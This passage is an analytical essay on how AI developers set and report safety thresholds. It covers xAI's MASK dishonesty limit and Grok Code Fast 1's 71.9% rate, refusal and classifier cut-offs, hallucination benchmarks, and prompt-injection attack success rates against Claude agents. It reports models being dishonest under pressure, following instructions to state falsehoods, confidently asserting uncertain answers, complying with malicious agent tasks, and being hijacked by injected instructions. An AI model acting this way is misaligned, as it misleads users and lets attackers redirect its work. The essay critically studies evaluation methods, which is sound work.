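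The first test of the rule came within a week. The model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, is dated August 26, 2025, and reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model even though it missed the criterion of 1 in 2. The card does not mention the criterion, and xAI did not invoke the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks.

xAI concluded that the overall risk of misuse and loss of control was low because Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable than Grok 4 in every potentially dangerous area that the company measured. It also expected people to use the model for programming and not widely as a general assistant, so it wrote that the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that the high dishonesty rate was partly due to safety training that had taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear harmful intent.

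The argument from weaker capabilities has some force, because a model that can do little damage needs less protection. But the framework made the MASK threshold a condition for deployment without exempting weaker models or programming tools. The argument from intended use is less convincing. In the same card, xAI explains that it ran these tests because people can use the model for general-purpose chat. A programming agent could also cause trouble by misreporting what it has done, even if nobody uses it for chat.

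The card does not show whether the model met the other criterion. It reports an answer rate of 0% on xAI's standard refusal set, with and without jailbreaks, but that set covers serious crimes in general, and the card does not say it is the same set as the one built with SecureBio. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents, the model complied with 17% of requests even without a jailbreak. Whether the model would have met a 5% ceiling therefore depends on the test set.

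A model's settings can have a similar effect. Microsoft Azure's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for a later xAI model, reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. Only the reasoning setting met the threshold, and the framework did not specify which setting had to meet it.

### Frameworks that ask for a judgment

Other large developers have mostly avoided such numbers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the research organisation METR, singles out xAI and the smaller developer Magic for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Usually, a developer first describes a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Once a model has that capability, the developer must show that its safeguards are good enough.

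| Developer and date of policy | Percentage for safeguards | Standard for safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, August 2025 to June 2026 | Under 5% of restricted queries answered; under 50% dishonest on MASK | Results below both thresholds, unless expected benefits outweigh the risk |
| xAI, from June 2026 | None | Remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Classifiers at least as robust as its first generation |
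| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | None published | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as of December 2025 | None | Mitigations that suit the model's capability or risk level |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first safeguard classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic supplements them with red-teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks) and intelligence about real attackers. It recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that jailbreaks cannot defeat the safeguards reliably and for long.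 If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons, the case should also cover well-resourced teams. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation for ordinary weapons, but it "cannot make guarantees" when facing "continually adaptive attackers".

A standard stated in words can be hard to apply. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required its models to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" them and listed seven criteria. When Anthropic reported on its safeguards under that standard, it acknowledged that the requirement might have several reasonable interpretations and then set out its own, so the company being judged also decided what the standard meant.

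OpenAI comes closer to setting a number but does not publish one. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to choose, for each safeguard, a way to measure effectiveness and an "efficacy threshold". An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards together reduce the risk sufficiently, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, up from 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release, but gave no rate at which it would have concluded the opposite. The 91.5% covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also relies on classifiers and monitoring, so the remaining 8.5% of requests did not necessarily get through.

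*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, approves of the general direction on misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". That criticism of the standard is fair, but the evidence OpenAI proposes to collect is better suited to an adaptive adversary than xAI's single answer rate was. Its examples include how often red-teamers succeed relative to the resources they use, how common jailbreaks were in earlier releases, how quickly the company fixes a new one, and how many accounts a red-teamer can create without detection, which affects how many attempts an attacker can make. OpenAI offers these only as examples and does not commit to any of them. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

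The METR comparison quotes the other four companies mainly on capabilities. Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical risk level and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Microsoft sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical. It argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. Microsoft's definition of low risk for weapons includes a model that does not respond to dangerous queries, so refusals could affect a model's capability rating, as they could have under xAI's draft.

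A framework with numbers is not necessarily stricter than one without. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon say they will try to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, and say when or how often they will test. It credits xAI with neither. xAI's numbers did have the advantage that outsiders could check them. Anyone who read both the framework and the model card could see that 71.9% was above 50%, whereas no published result could show so plainly that a safeguard had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

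### What European, Californian and British guidance adds

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers for each serious risk it identifies. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk, but the code does not require them to measure refusal rates. A developer must therefore state how dangerous a model could become before the rules change, but it chooses the numbers itself. Both xAI and OpenAI wrote their 2026 frameworks with the code in mind, which probably explains some of the language they share about tiers and acceptance.

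California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. This gives a published percentage more force, because a company that misses its own threshold may now have broken the law as well as a promise. It could also discourage companies from publishing percentages at all. It is not known whether this influenced xAI, which kept both numbers in the first version it wrote for the law.

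The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, focuses on the safeguards themselves. In its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, it asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and then justify why the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute prescribes no success rate. The main contribution of the principles is the order of the steps, because a developer who writes down the requirement first cannot as easily adjust it to fit the result.

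### Setting a classifier's cut-off

A developer that wants a numerical threshold has to set at least one inside the product. A safeguard classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks requests that score above a cut-off chosen by the developer. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Only a better classifier or more information about the user can reduce both errors at once.

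When harmful requests are rare, the trade is worse than it looks from the percentages. Suppose users send a biology service 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and the developer can choose between three cut-offs (all numbers invented).

| Cut-off | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
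| High | 80 | 20 | 500 (0.05%) | 13.8% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 5,000 (0.5%) | 1.9% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 20,000 (2%) | 0.5% |

At the low cut-off, the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and blocks only 2% of harmless ones, but about 202 of every 203 requests it blocks are harmless.

Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide, because a classifier that blocked nothing would be right about 99.99% of all requests.

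Each step down also buys less. Moving from the high to the medium cut-off catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each extra catch. Moving from medium to low catches only four more and blocks 15,000, or 3,750 for each. The developer can compare these prices with its own view of the two errors by calculating

total cost = missed attacks × M + false refusals × F,

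where M is the harm from one missed attack and F the harm from one false refusal. If M is 1,000 times F, the total is 20,500 F at the high cut-off, 10,000 F at the medium one and 21,000 F at the low one, so the medium cut-off is best. The low cut-off becomes the best choice only if M is more than 3,750 times F. A developer who announces a target of 99% has therefore taken a position on how many harmless requests one attack is worth, whether or not it did the sum.

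Knowing who is asking can make a classifier's blocks more accurate. Suppose the same 100 harmful requests came from a group of suspicious accounts that sent only 10,000 harmless ones. At the low cut-off, the classifier would block 200 harmless requests and 99 harmful ones, so about a third of its blocks would be correct. OpenAI's Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Anthropic adjusts in the opposite direction, exempting some trusted users from its classifiers.

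The catch rates in the table would not hold against an adaptive attacker. Someone who learns to make a dangerous request look harmless might get through 60% of the time at the medium cut-off instead of 5%. The developer would still have 5,000 false refusals, but much less protection. Lowering the cut-off might not help. If the disguised request scores the same as an ordinary question, the developer cannot block one without blocking the other.

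### Where thresholds come from

The ratio of M to F has to come from somewhere, and the same is true of any safeguard threshold. In principle a developer could derive it from a model of the harm. Let N be the number of people a year who seriously try to obtain dangerous help, u the extra chance that someone who obtains it causes a catastrophe, H the number of deaths in a catastrophe, and T the expected number of deaths a year that the developer is willing to accept. The largest tolerable share of attackers who get through is then

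T / (N × u × H).

Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, the chance u is 1 in 10,000, an attack kills 100 people, and the developer tolerates 0.1 deaths a year (these numbers are also invented). The safeguards can then fail for at most 1% of attackers. If each attacker makes 100 independent attempts, all equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt must be no more than about 0.01%, far stricter than 1 in 20. If u is 1 in 1,000, the tolerable share of attackers falls to 0.1%. If u is 1 in a million, the safeguards could fail for every attacker without exceeding the tolerance. Nobody knows u to within a factor of ten, so the answer is very uncertain. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to state its assumptions and can see which ones matter. OpenAI and xAI both write in their 2026 frameworks that they estimate the probability and severity of harm, but neither derives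 a safeguard percentage from those estimates.

A threshold based on past performance is easier to measure, because a tester can run the same attacks on the old and new safeguards. Anthropic promises to stay at least as robust as its first classifiers, and OpenAI compares Astra with the model before it. Such a standard prevents backsliding, but it does not establish that the old safeguards were good enough. Even if they were, a more capable model does more damage each time they fail, and attackers have had longer to practise. Astra left about a fifth as many jailbreak attempts unrefused as its predecessor, which is a large improvement but little evidence about whether a rate of 8.5% is tolerable.

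Developers may also consider their competitors' safeguards. If another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own, provided that it announces the change, remains more protective than the competitor, and does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever others did. Since version 3, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a company that pauses by itself may leave the least careful developers to set the pace. This argument has some merit, since refusing a question protects nobody if a rival's model will answer it, but the danger is that every company can use it to justify weaker safeguards.

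Some developers define dangerous capabilities against a baseline that doesn't change as new models are released. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. If the baseline included each newly released model, the next one would look less significant, and many small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single model crossing a threshold.

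User tolerance also affects where a developer sets the cut-off. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It plans to recalibrate them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is reasonable because false refusals also do harm, for instance by blocking someone trying to repair a vulnerable system. But developers are more likely to hear about false refusals than missed attacks, because blocked customers can complain the same day and successful attackers have reason to keep quiet. A developer who adjusts the cut-off in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it, unless its own testers look for missed attacks just as persistently.

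## Hallucination benchmarks: error rates without an opponent

Few users try to make a model state falsehoods, so a hallucination rate usually measures reliability. If testers draw questions at random from real traffic, the share of false answers in the sample estimates the share users will get. Suppose they check 2,000 answers and find that 100 are false. The hallucination rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the next million questions of the same kind should produce between 40,000 and 60,000 false answers.

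The forecast holds only for questions of the same kind, however, and developers often test on much harder ones.

### Which questions the testers ask

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason why error rates vary so much with the subject. In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge collection of text. It can learn the patterns behind some facts, such as spellings. The birthdays of little-known people follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular date can only guess. The researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

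Their proof uses the language model as a judge of statements. Take a collection of plausible statements, of which V are true and E are false. Build a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Then classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as false otherwise. If this rule gets a share m of the test wrong, the share of false statements among those the model generates is at least

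2m − V/E − d.

Here d is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. The paper argues that this gap is small after pretraining. For birthdays, V/E is also small, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate many false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

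The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. A developer can train it further to decline such questions, so the theory does not imply that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. The theory also explains why the same model can have very different hallucination rates on a benchmark about famous events and one about obscure people.

OpenAI has published rates for both ordinary and difficult questions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, covers the conversations that people were actually having with ChatGPT. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to that model's system card, the company used three harder sets of prompts:

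- conversations that depend heavily on facts
- conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

OpenAI warns that the resulting rates "do not reflect production prevalence". It chose difficult prompts to get a sensitive signal of progress, which is sensible because a test on which every model scores 99% cannot show which model is better. The rates are therefore mainly useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on all three sets, but errors on everyday questions may not have fallen by the same proportion.

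Selecting questions that earlier models got wrong can also distort the comparison. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. If a tester keeps only the questions the older model failed, the newer model will get 10% of them wrong and appear ten times better, even though the two are equally good. Running the older model again on those questions reduces this effect if its errors are partly random, but not if it makes the same mistakes every time.

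Users also report only the errors they notice, so a set built from their reports will contain few of the plausible mistakes that nobody caught, which may be the most harmful.

### Declined answers and denominators

A model can lower its error rate simply by answering less. Suppose three models take the same test of 1,000 questions (all numbers invented).

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Errors per question | Errors per answer given | Correct minus wrong |
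| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 700 | 200 | 100 | 20% | 22.2% | 500 |
| B | 550 | 50 | 400 | 5% | 8.3% | 500 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 900 | 3% | 30% | 40 |

Model A gave 200 wrong answers, which is 20% of the 1,000 questions and 22.2% of the 900 it answered. Model C has the lowest error rate per question, because it answers almost nothing, but the highest error rate per answer. Errors per answer is the more informative rate for someone who relies on a model, because it measures how often the model's answers are wrong. That person also needs to know how many questions the model declines. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank A first, although A makes four times as many errors as B.

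Long answers complicate the denominator further, because one reply can contain several claims. In OpenAI's 2025 chart, the reasoning model o3 looks marginally better than GPT-4o by the share of claims that were incorrect (12.7% against 12.9%), but worse by the share of replies with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%).

The chart's best model, GPT-5 with reasoning, got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of replies. It averaged 7.2 correct claims per reply, which implies about 7.5 claims in all. If errors were independent, about 29% of replies would contain at least one. The reported 4.8% is much lower, probably because it leaves out minor errors, so it does not mean 95% of replies were free of mistakes.

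### Confidence targets

The last column of the table treats models A and B as equal. Whether they are depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, propose that benchmarks specify that harm explicitly.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" criticizes most benchmarks for giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while declining has none. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore trains it to guess. The paper examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for declining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

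"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

To see why this penalty produces the right threshold, let p be the model's probability of being correct and c the penalty for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is

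p × 1 − (1 − p) × c.

Declining scores zero, so answering pays only when p is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

p > c / (1 + c).

If c is t/(1 − t), then 1 + c is 1/(1 − t), and c/(1 + c) is exactly t. A target of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1 point, a target of 75% needs 3, and a target of 90% needs 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, which is a slip. By its own formula, a penalty of 2 matches a target of about 67%.)

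If both models' answers stay the same, a penalty of 3 gives model A 100 points and model B 400, while a penalty of 9 gives A −1,100 and B 100. In practice, a model that followed the stated rule would decline more questions as the penalty rose, and the authors argue that a single model could then be the best at every target.

By the same calculation, if a correct answer is worth G to the user and a wrong one does harm L, the model should answer only when its confidence is above L/(L + G). For a visitor who asks when a museum opens, a wrong answer might do three times as much harm as a right one does good, which gives a threshold of 75%. For a drug dose, the ratio might be 999 to 1, which gives a threshold of 99.9%. Declining can also do harm, because the user has to look elsewhere. If that harm is D, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(L + G). With L = 3, G = 1 and D = 1, the museum visitor would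 want an answer whenever the model's confidence is above 50%.

Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm differs between tasks and users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them.

### Can models follow a stated target?

The proposal assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right and act on the estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers some support. In 1,000 trials without a stated threshold, Google's Gemma 27B model usually answered when its measured confidence was above 38.6% and declined when it was lower. That cutoff would suit a penalty of about 0.63 points per wrong answer, so a user making a high-stakes decision would want a more cautious model. In a later phase, the researchers stated thresholds, and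 Gemma declined more often when the threshold was higher.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models under stated scoring rules, distinguishes declining more often from obeying the threshold. Suppose a model with a 90% threshold gives half its answers with certainty and the other half at 85% confidence. On average 92.5% of its answers will be correct, which looks like compliance, although half of them fell below the threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy and errors across many thresholds, which would catch a model that ignores the stated threshold, but a tester also has to check the least certain answers separately.

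A model may also fail to convey relevant information it has. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

Grading mistakes matter more under this scheme. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer can fail an exact-match test because the benchmark's answer list omits it. With a target of 90%, a model loses 10 points when such an answer is marked wrong, the one point it should have earned plus the nine-point penalty. If the grader rejects 5% of correct answers, a model has to be about 94.7% sure, rather than the 90% in the test's instructions, before answering raises its expected score.

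Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude. A biography counts as an error whether it has one wrong date or ten, and a reply that hedges or asks a question fits none of the categories well. They also note that searching the web helps with many facts, but that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Even with better grading, a model could learn to follow the rule only when its instructions include it and keep guessing the rest of the time. Ordinary users do not state a confidence target when they ask a question, so developers would still need to test the model on questions without one.

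### Hallucination rates in recent system cards

Anthropic already penalizes wrong answers when it tests factual recall. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of one of its system cards, the company runs three benchmarks without web access, including a set of difficult questions written by people. It grades answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and its main figure is the share correct minus the share incorrect.

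This equals a penalty of 1, so a model that is 60% sure still gains by answering. The figure is fairer than plain accuracy, but it suits questions where a wrong answer does no more harm than a correct answer does good. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on this kind of test. The newer model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, so the additional wrong answers must have slightly outnumbered the additional correct ones.

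OpenAI now tests for hallucinations mainly with conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it measured how often Astra made any error in its reply and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI expects the absolute rates to be much higher than in normal use. It used the same test for its October releases, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

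The publicly reported number came from a different source, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A table there gives results on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark may measure false claims about the model's own capabilities rather than about the world. It appears in the table's alignment section, and elsewhere the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination" test on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the two descriptions probably refer to the same test. If they do, the 4.2% covers claims such as having sent an email or being able to open a file, and has little to do with the model's accuracy on subjects such as history. The Next Web (2026) reported the result as a fall in the model's "hallucination rate", which most readers would take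 to mean false statements about the world.

The published figure also changed. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement for Fortune magazine. Astra's rate was 4.2% at first, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That explanation is reasonable for a score near 60%, but two points is about half of a 4.2% rate.

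Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out the sampling error. The margin of error on the 4.2% rate would be about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and about 0.6 with 5,000. OpenAI also notes that its launch scores are the best it recorded across levels of reasoning effort, so someone using a faster setting may see more errors.

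In the hallucination sections of the August and Astra cards, OpenAI does not give a rate that would have stopped the release. xAI's former MASK limit came closest to a published threshold, but a model that made the same factual mistake with and without pressure to lie would have passed.

### When someone plants the error

All these rates were measured without anyone trying to cause errors. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues deliberately tried to cause them. They wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave the cases to six language models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real.

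Averaged across the models, this happened in 66% of cases. A prompt designed to prevent such errors lowered the average to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Making the models' answers less random did not help significantly. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so its rates are a poor guide to current products, but the size of the effect is still informative. A model that rarely invents a disease on its own may readily discuss an invented one that the user mentions.

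Because the authors used a static attack set, even the 23% is not an upper limit.

False details also turn up without any attacker, for instance when a doctor misremembers the name of a test. Let q be the share of prompts that contain a false detail, r the error rate on sound prompts and s the error rate on prompts with a false detail. The overall rate is

(1 − q) × r + q × s.

Suppose 1% of prompts contain a false detail, and the model errs on 50% of those and 4% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then 4.46%. Halving the error rate on prompts with a false detail would lower the overall rate only to 4.21%, so a developer who watched the overall figure would barely notice a large improvement or an equally large deterioration. An attacker includes a false detail in every prompt, so the model's error rate on the attacker's prompts is 50%.

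Hallucination becomes a security question when someone gains from a false answer and can influence what the model reads or choose what to ask it. A company might fill web pages with false claims about a rival's product, hoping chatbots will repeat them. This resembles prompt injection, except that the pages contain no instructions, so a classifier that looks for hidden instructions would have nothing to detect. A business that deploys a model can mislead its users more directly, by instructing the model to make false claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow such instructions when it knew the claims were false but judged the harm to be low.

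The user can be the opponent too. Suppose an airline's assistant misstates the refund policy in one conversation out of 1,000, sometimes in the customer's favour. That rate may be acceptable for ordinary customers. But a customer who wants a written promise of a refund can start 1,000 conversations and keep any that contains one. If each conversation has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a false promise in the customer's favour, the chance of getting at least one is 39%. A separate program that checks each refund promise against the policy before the assistant sends it would protect the airline better than a further reduction in the error rate.

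## System cards: how attack success is reported

When developers test a model against attackers, they usually publish the results in its system card. Six facts determine what an attack success rate means: whether it counts attempts or targets, how many attempts each target got, which product was attacked, whether extra safeguards were on, whether the attacker could adapt, and who the attacker was. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives most of these facts for prompt injection. The rates for this one model range from 0% to 32.5%.

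### Seven results for one model

All results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. "Computer use" means operating a graphical interface, as a person would with a mouse and keyboard.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | Up to 15 | Off | 0.2% | 2.0% (probability within 15 attempts) |
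| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | Off | 0.56% | 13 (32.5%) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 (10%) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | Off | 0.54% | 1 (7.1%) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 (7.1%) |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | Off | 3.70% | 11 (8.5%) |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 |

Probes are classifiers that inspect what the agent reads before the agent acts on it. Auto mode combines them with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

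Opus 5 is about equally robust in coding and computer use when measured by the share of attempts that succeed, but it does more than four times worse in coding when measured by the share of scenarios with at least one success. The computer-use rate of 0.54% comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. The attacker succeeded there 7.5% of the time, so about nine attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. In each of the other 13 scenarios, the attacker failed in all 200 attempts. In coding, the attacker had about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, spread over 13 scenarios. A company that wants to use the agent for one narrow task needs to know whether that task resembles a breakable scenario, which it can't learn from either percentage.

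Anthropic presents the coding, computer-use and browser results together as tests against adaptive attackers, but the attackers had adapted to different things. In the coding test, Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, refined its attacks on the 40 scenarios by attacking an earlier set of models. Anthropic then used it against Opus 5 in the same scenarios. In the computer-use test, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. In the browser test, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and it is unclear whether they revised them after seeing how Opus 5 responded.

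The browser results also leave out a configuration that customers use. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs with probes, even when auto mode is off. Anthropic left out the probes-only setting to compare the bare model with its safest configuration. The attack success rate for a customer who uses Cowork without auto mode is therefore somewhere between the two published rates, 3.70% and 0%.

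### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Anthropic's system cards look like a series, because each tests the same three surfaces and reports similar rates. The next table shows the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once, with extended thinking on and extra safeguards off. The Opus 4.6 results come from the February 2026 card and the others from the Opus 5 card.

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 200 attempts | Browser, 10 attempts |
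| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 78.6% | 2.1% of 389 |
| Opus 4.8 | 57.5% of 40 | 50% of 14 | 62.8% of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 32.5% of 40 | 7.1% of 14 | 8.5% of 129 |

The tests changed between the February and July cards, so the higher attack success rates in July do not necessarily mean that the newer model is easier to hijack. In coding, attackers went from hijacking the agent in no scenarios to hijacking it in most, and the browser results rose even more steeply. For the February browser test, Anthropic's own automated attacker wrote ten attacks for each of 389 scenarios, and Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model viewed. The July browser test had 129 scenarios, chosen so that the model always saw the attack, and the attacks came from professionals. Both coding tests used Shade, but Gray Swan designed it to keep improving. Opus 4.6 does not appear in the July tables, so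 we cannot tell from the cards how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the attackers.

A stronger attacker could explain a jump of that size, as one did for Opus 4.5 in computer use. Anthropic saw the same effect with Opus 4.6 without extended thinking. With 200 attempts per goal, the original attacker broke 1 of 14 goals (7.14%) and the stronger one broke 12 (85.7%). Anthropic said it would use the stronger attacker in all future reporting, so the computer-use column is probably the most consistent of the three. It shows steady improvement, although 14 goals are too few to measure it precisely.

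The 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding means that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts at each goal, not 200 attempts overall. The other models' rates in that test are all multiples of one fortieth, so there were probably 40 goals and 8,000 attempts. This is much stronger evidence than 200 attempts would be, but it still covers only 40 goals. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar goals that the same attacker could achieve would be 7.2%.

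How effective safeguards look also depends on whether success is measured per attempt or per goal. Against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, the stronger computer-use attacker succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts without safeguards and 9.7% with them, a reduction of almost half. After 200 attempts, the safeguards reduced the number of goals broken only from 11 of 14 (78.6%) to 8 (57.1%), so a persistent attacker could often still succeed. Anthropic adds that this test used simplified scenarios in which the agent could always find the injection, and that real attacks would probably succeed less often.

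In the browser, the safeguards made far more difference. Without them, the red-teamers' attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded in 31.5% of attempts (roughly 406 of 1,290) and in 81 of 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded (0.08%). If an attacker found a way past the classifiers, Opus 4.8 would offer much less resistance than Opus 5. Anthropic says the attackers refined their attacks by interacting with the model but does not mention any practice against auto mode, so the classifiers may have faced a static set of attacks.

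A safeguard can also improve while its attack success rate gets worse. In February, Anthropic compared its previous browser safeguards with an updated version. Attacks on Opus 4.6 without extended thinking succeeded in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with the old safeguards and three (0.77%) with the new ones, but the new version raised 15 times fewer false alarms in production traffic. The two additional scenarios could easily be chance, and the trade looks sensible. But Anthropic published only the ratio of false alarms, not the rate, and it gives no false alarm rate beside the Opus 5 results, so a reader cannot tell how much harmless work auto mode interrupts to reach 0%.

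### The Gray Swan benchmark and its fixed pool

For Opus 5, Anthropic reported an indirect prompt injection benchmark that it built with Gray Swan, other developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a competition, participants looked for hidden instructions that would make frontier models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The competition had 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several of the target models.

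The benchmark replaced Agent Red Teaming, which Anthropic retired because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score and successive models were hard to tell apart. The two benchmarks use different scenarios and attacks, so attack success rates from one cannot be compared with those from the other.

An attacker drawing on this pool has a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5 and a 5.5% chance against Opus 4.8. The participants wrote the attacks before the test, so the attempts do not adapt to how Opus 5 responded to earlier ones.

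A small calculation shows what 15 attempts from a fixed pool amount to. Suppose a scenario has n attacks, of which c work on the model. If the attacker draws k of them at random without repeating any, the chance that at least one works is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The 1,130 attacks average about 40 per scenario. If exactly one of 40 works, 15 draws find it 37.5% of the time and 40 draws always find it. After that the pool is empty, although a real attacker could carry on.

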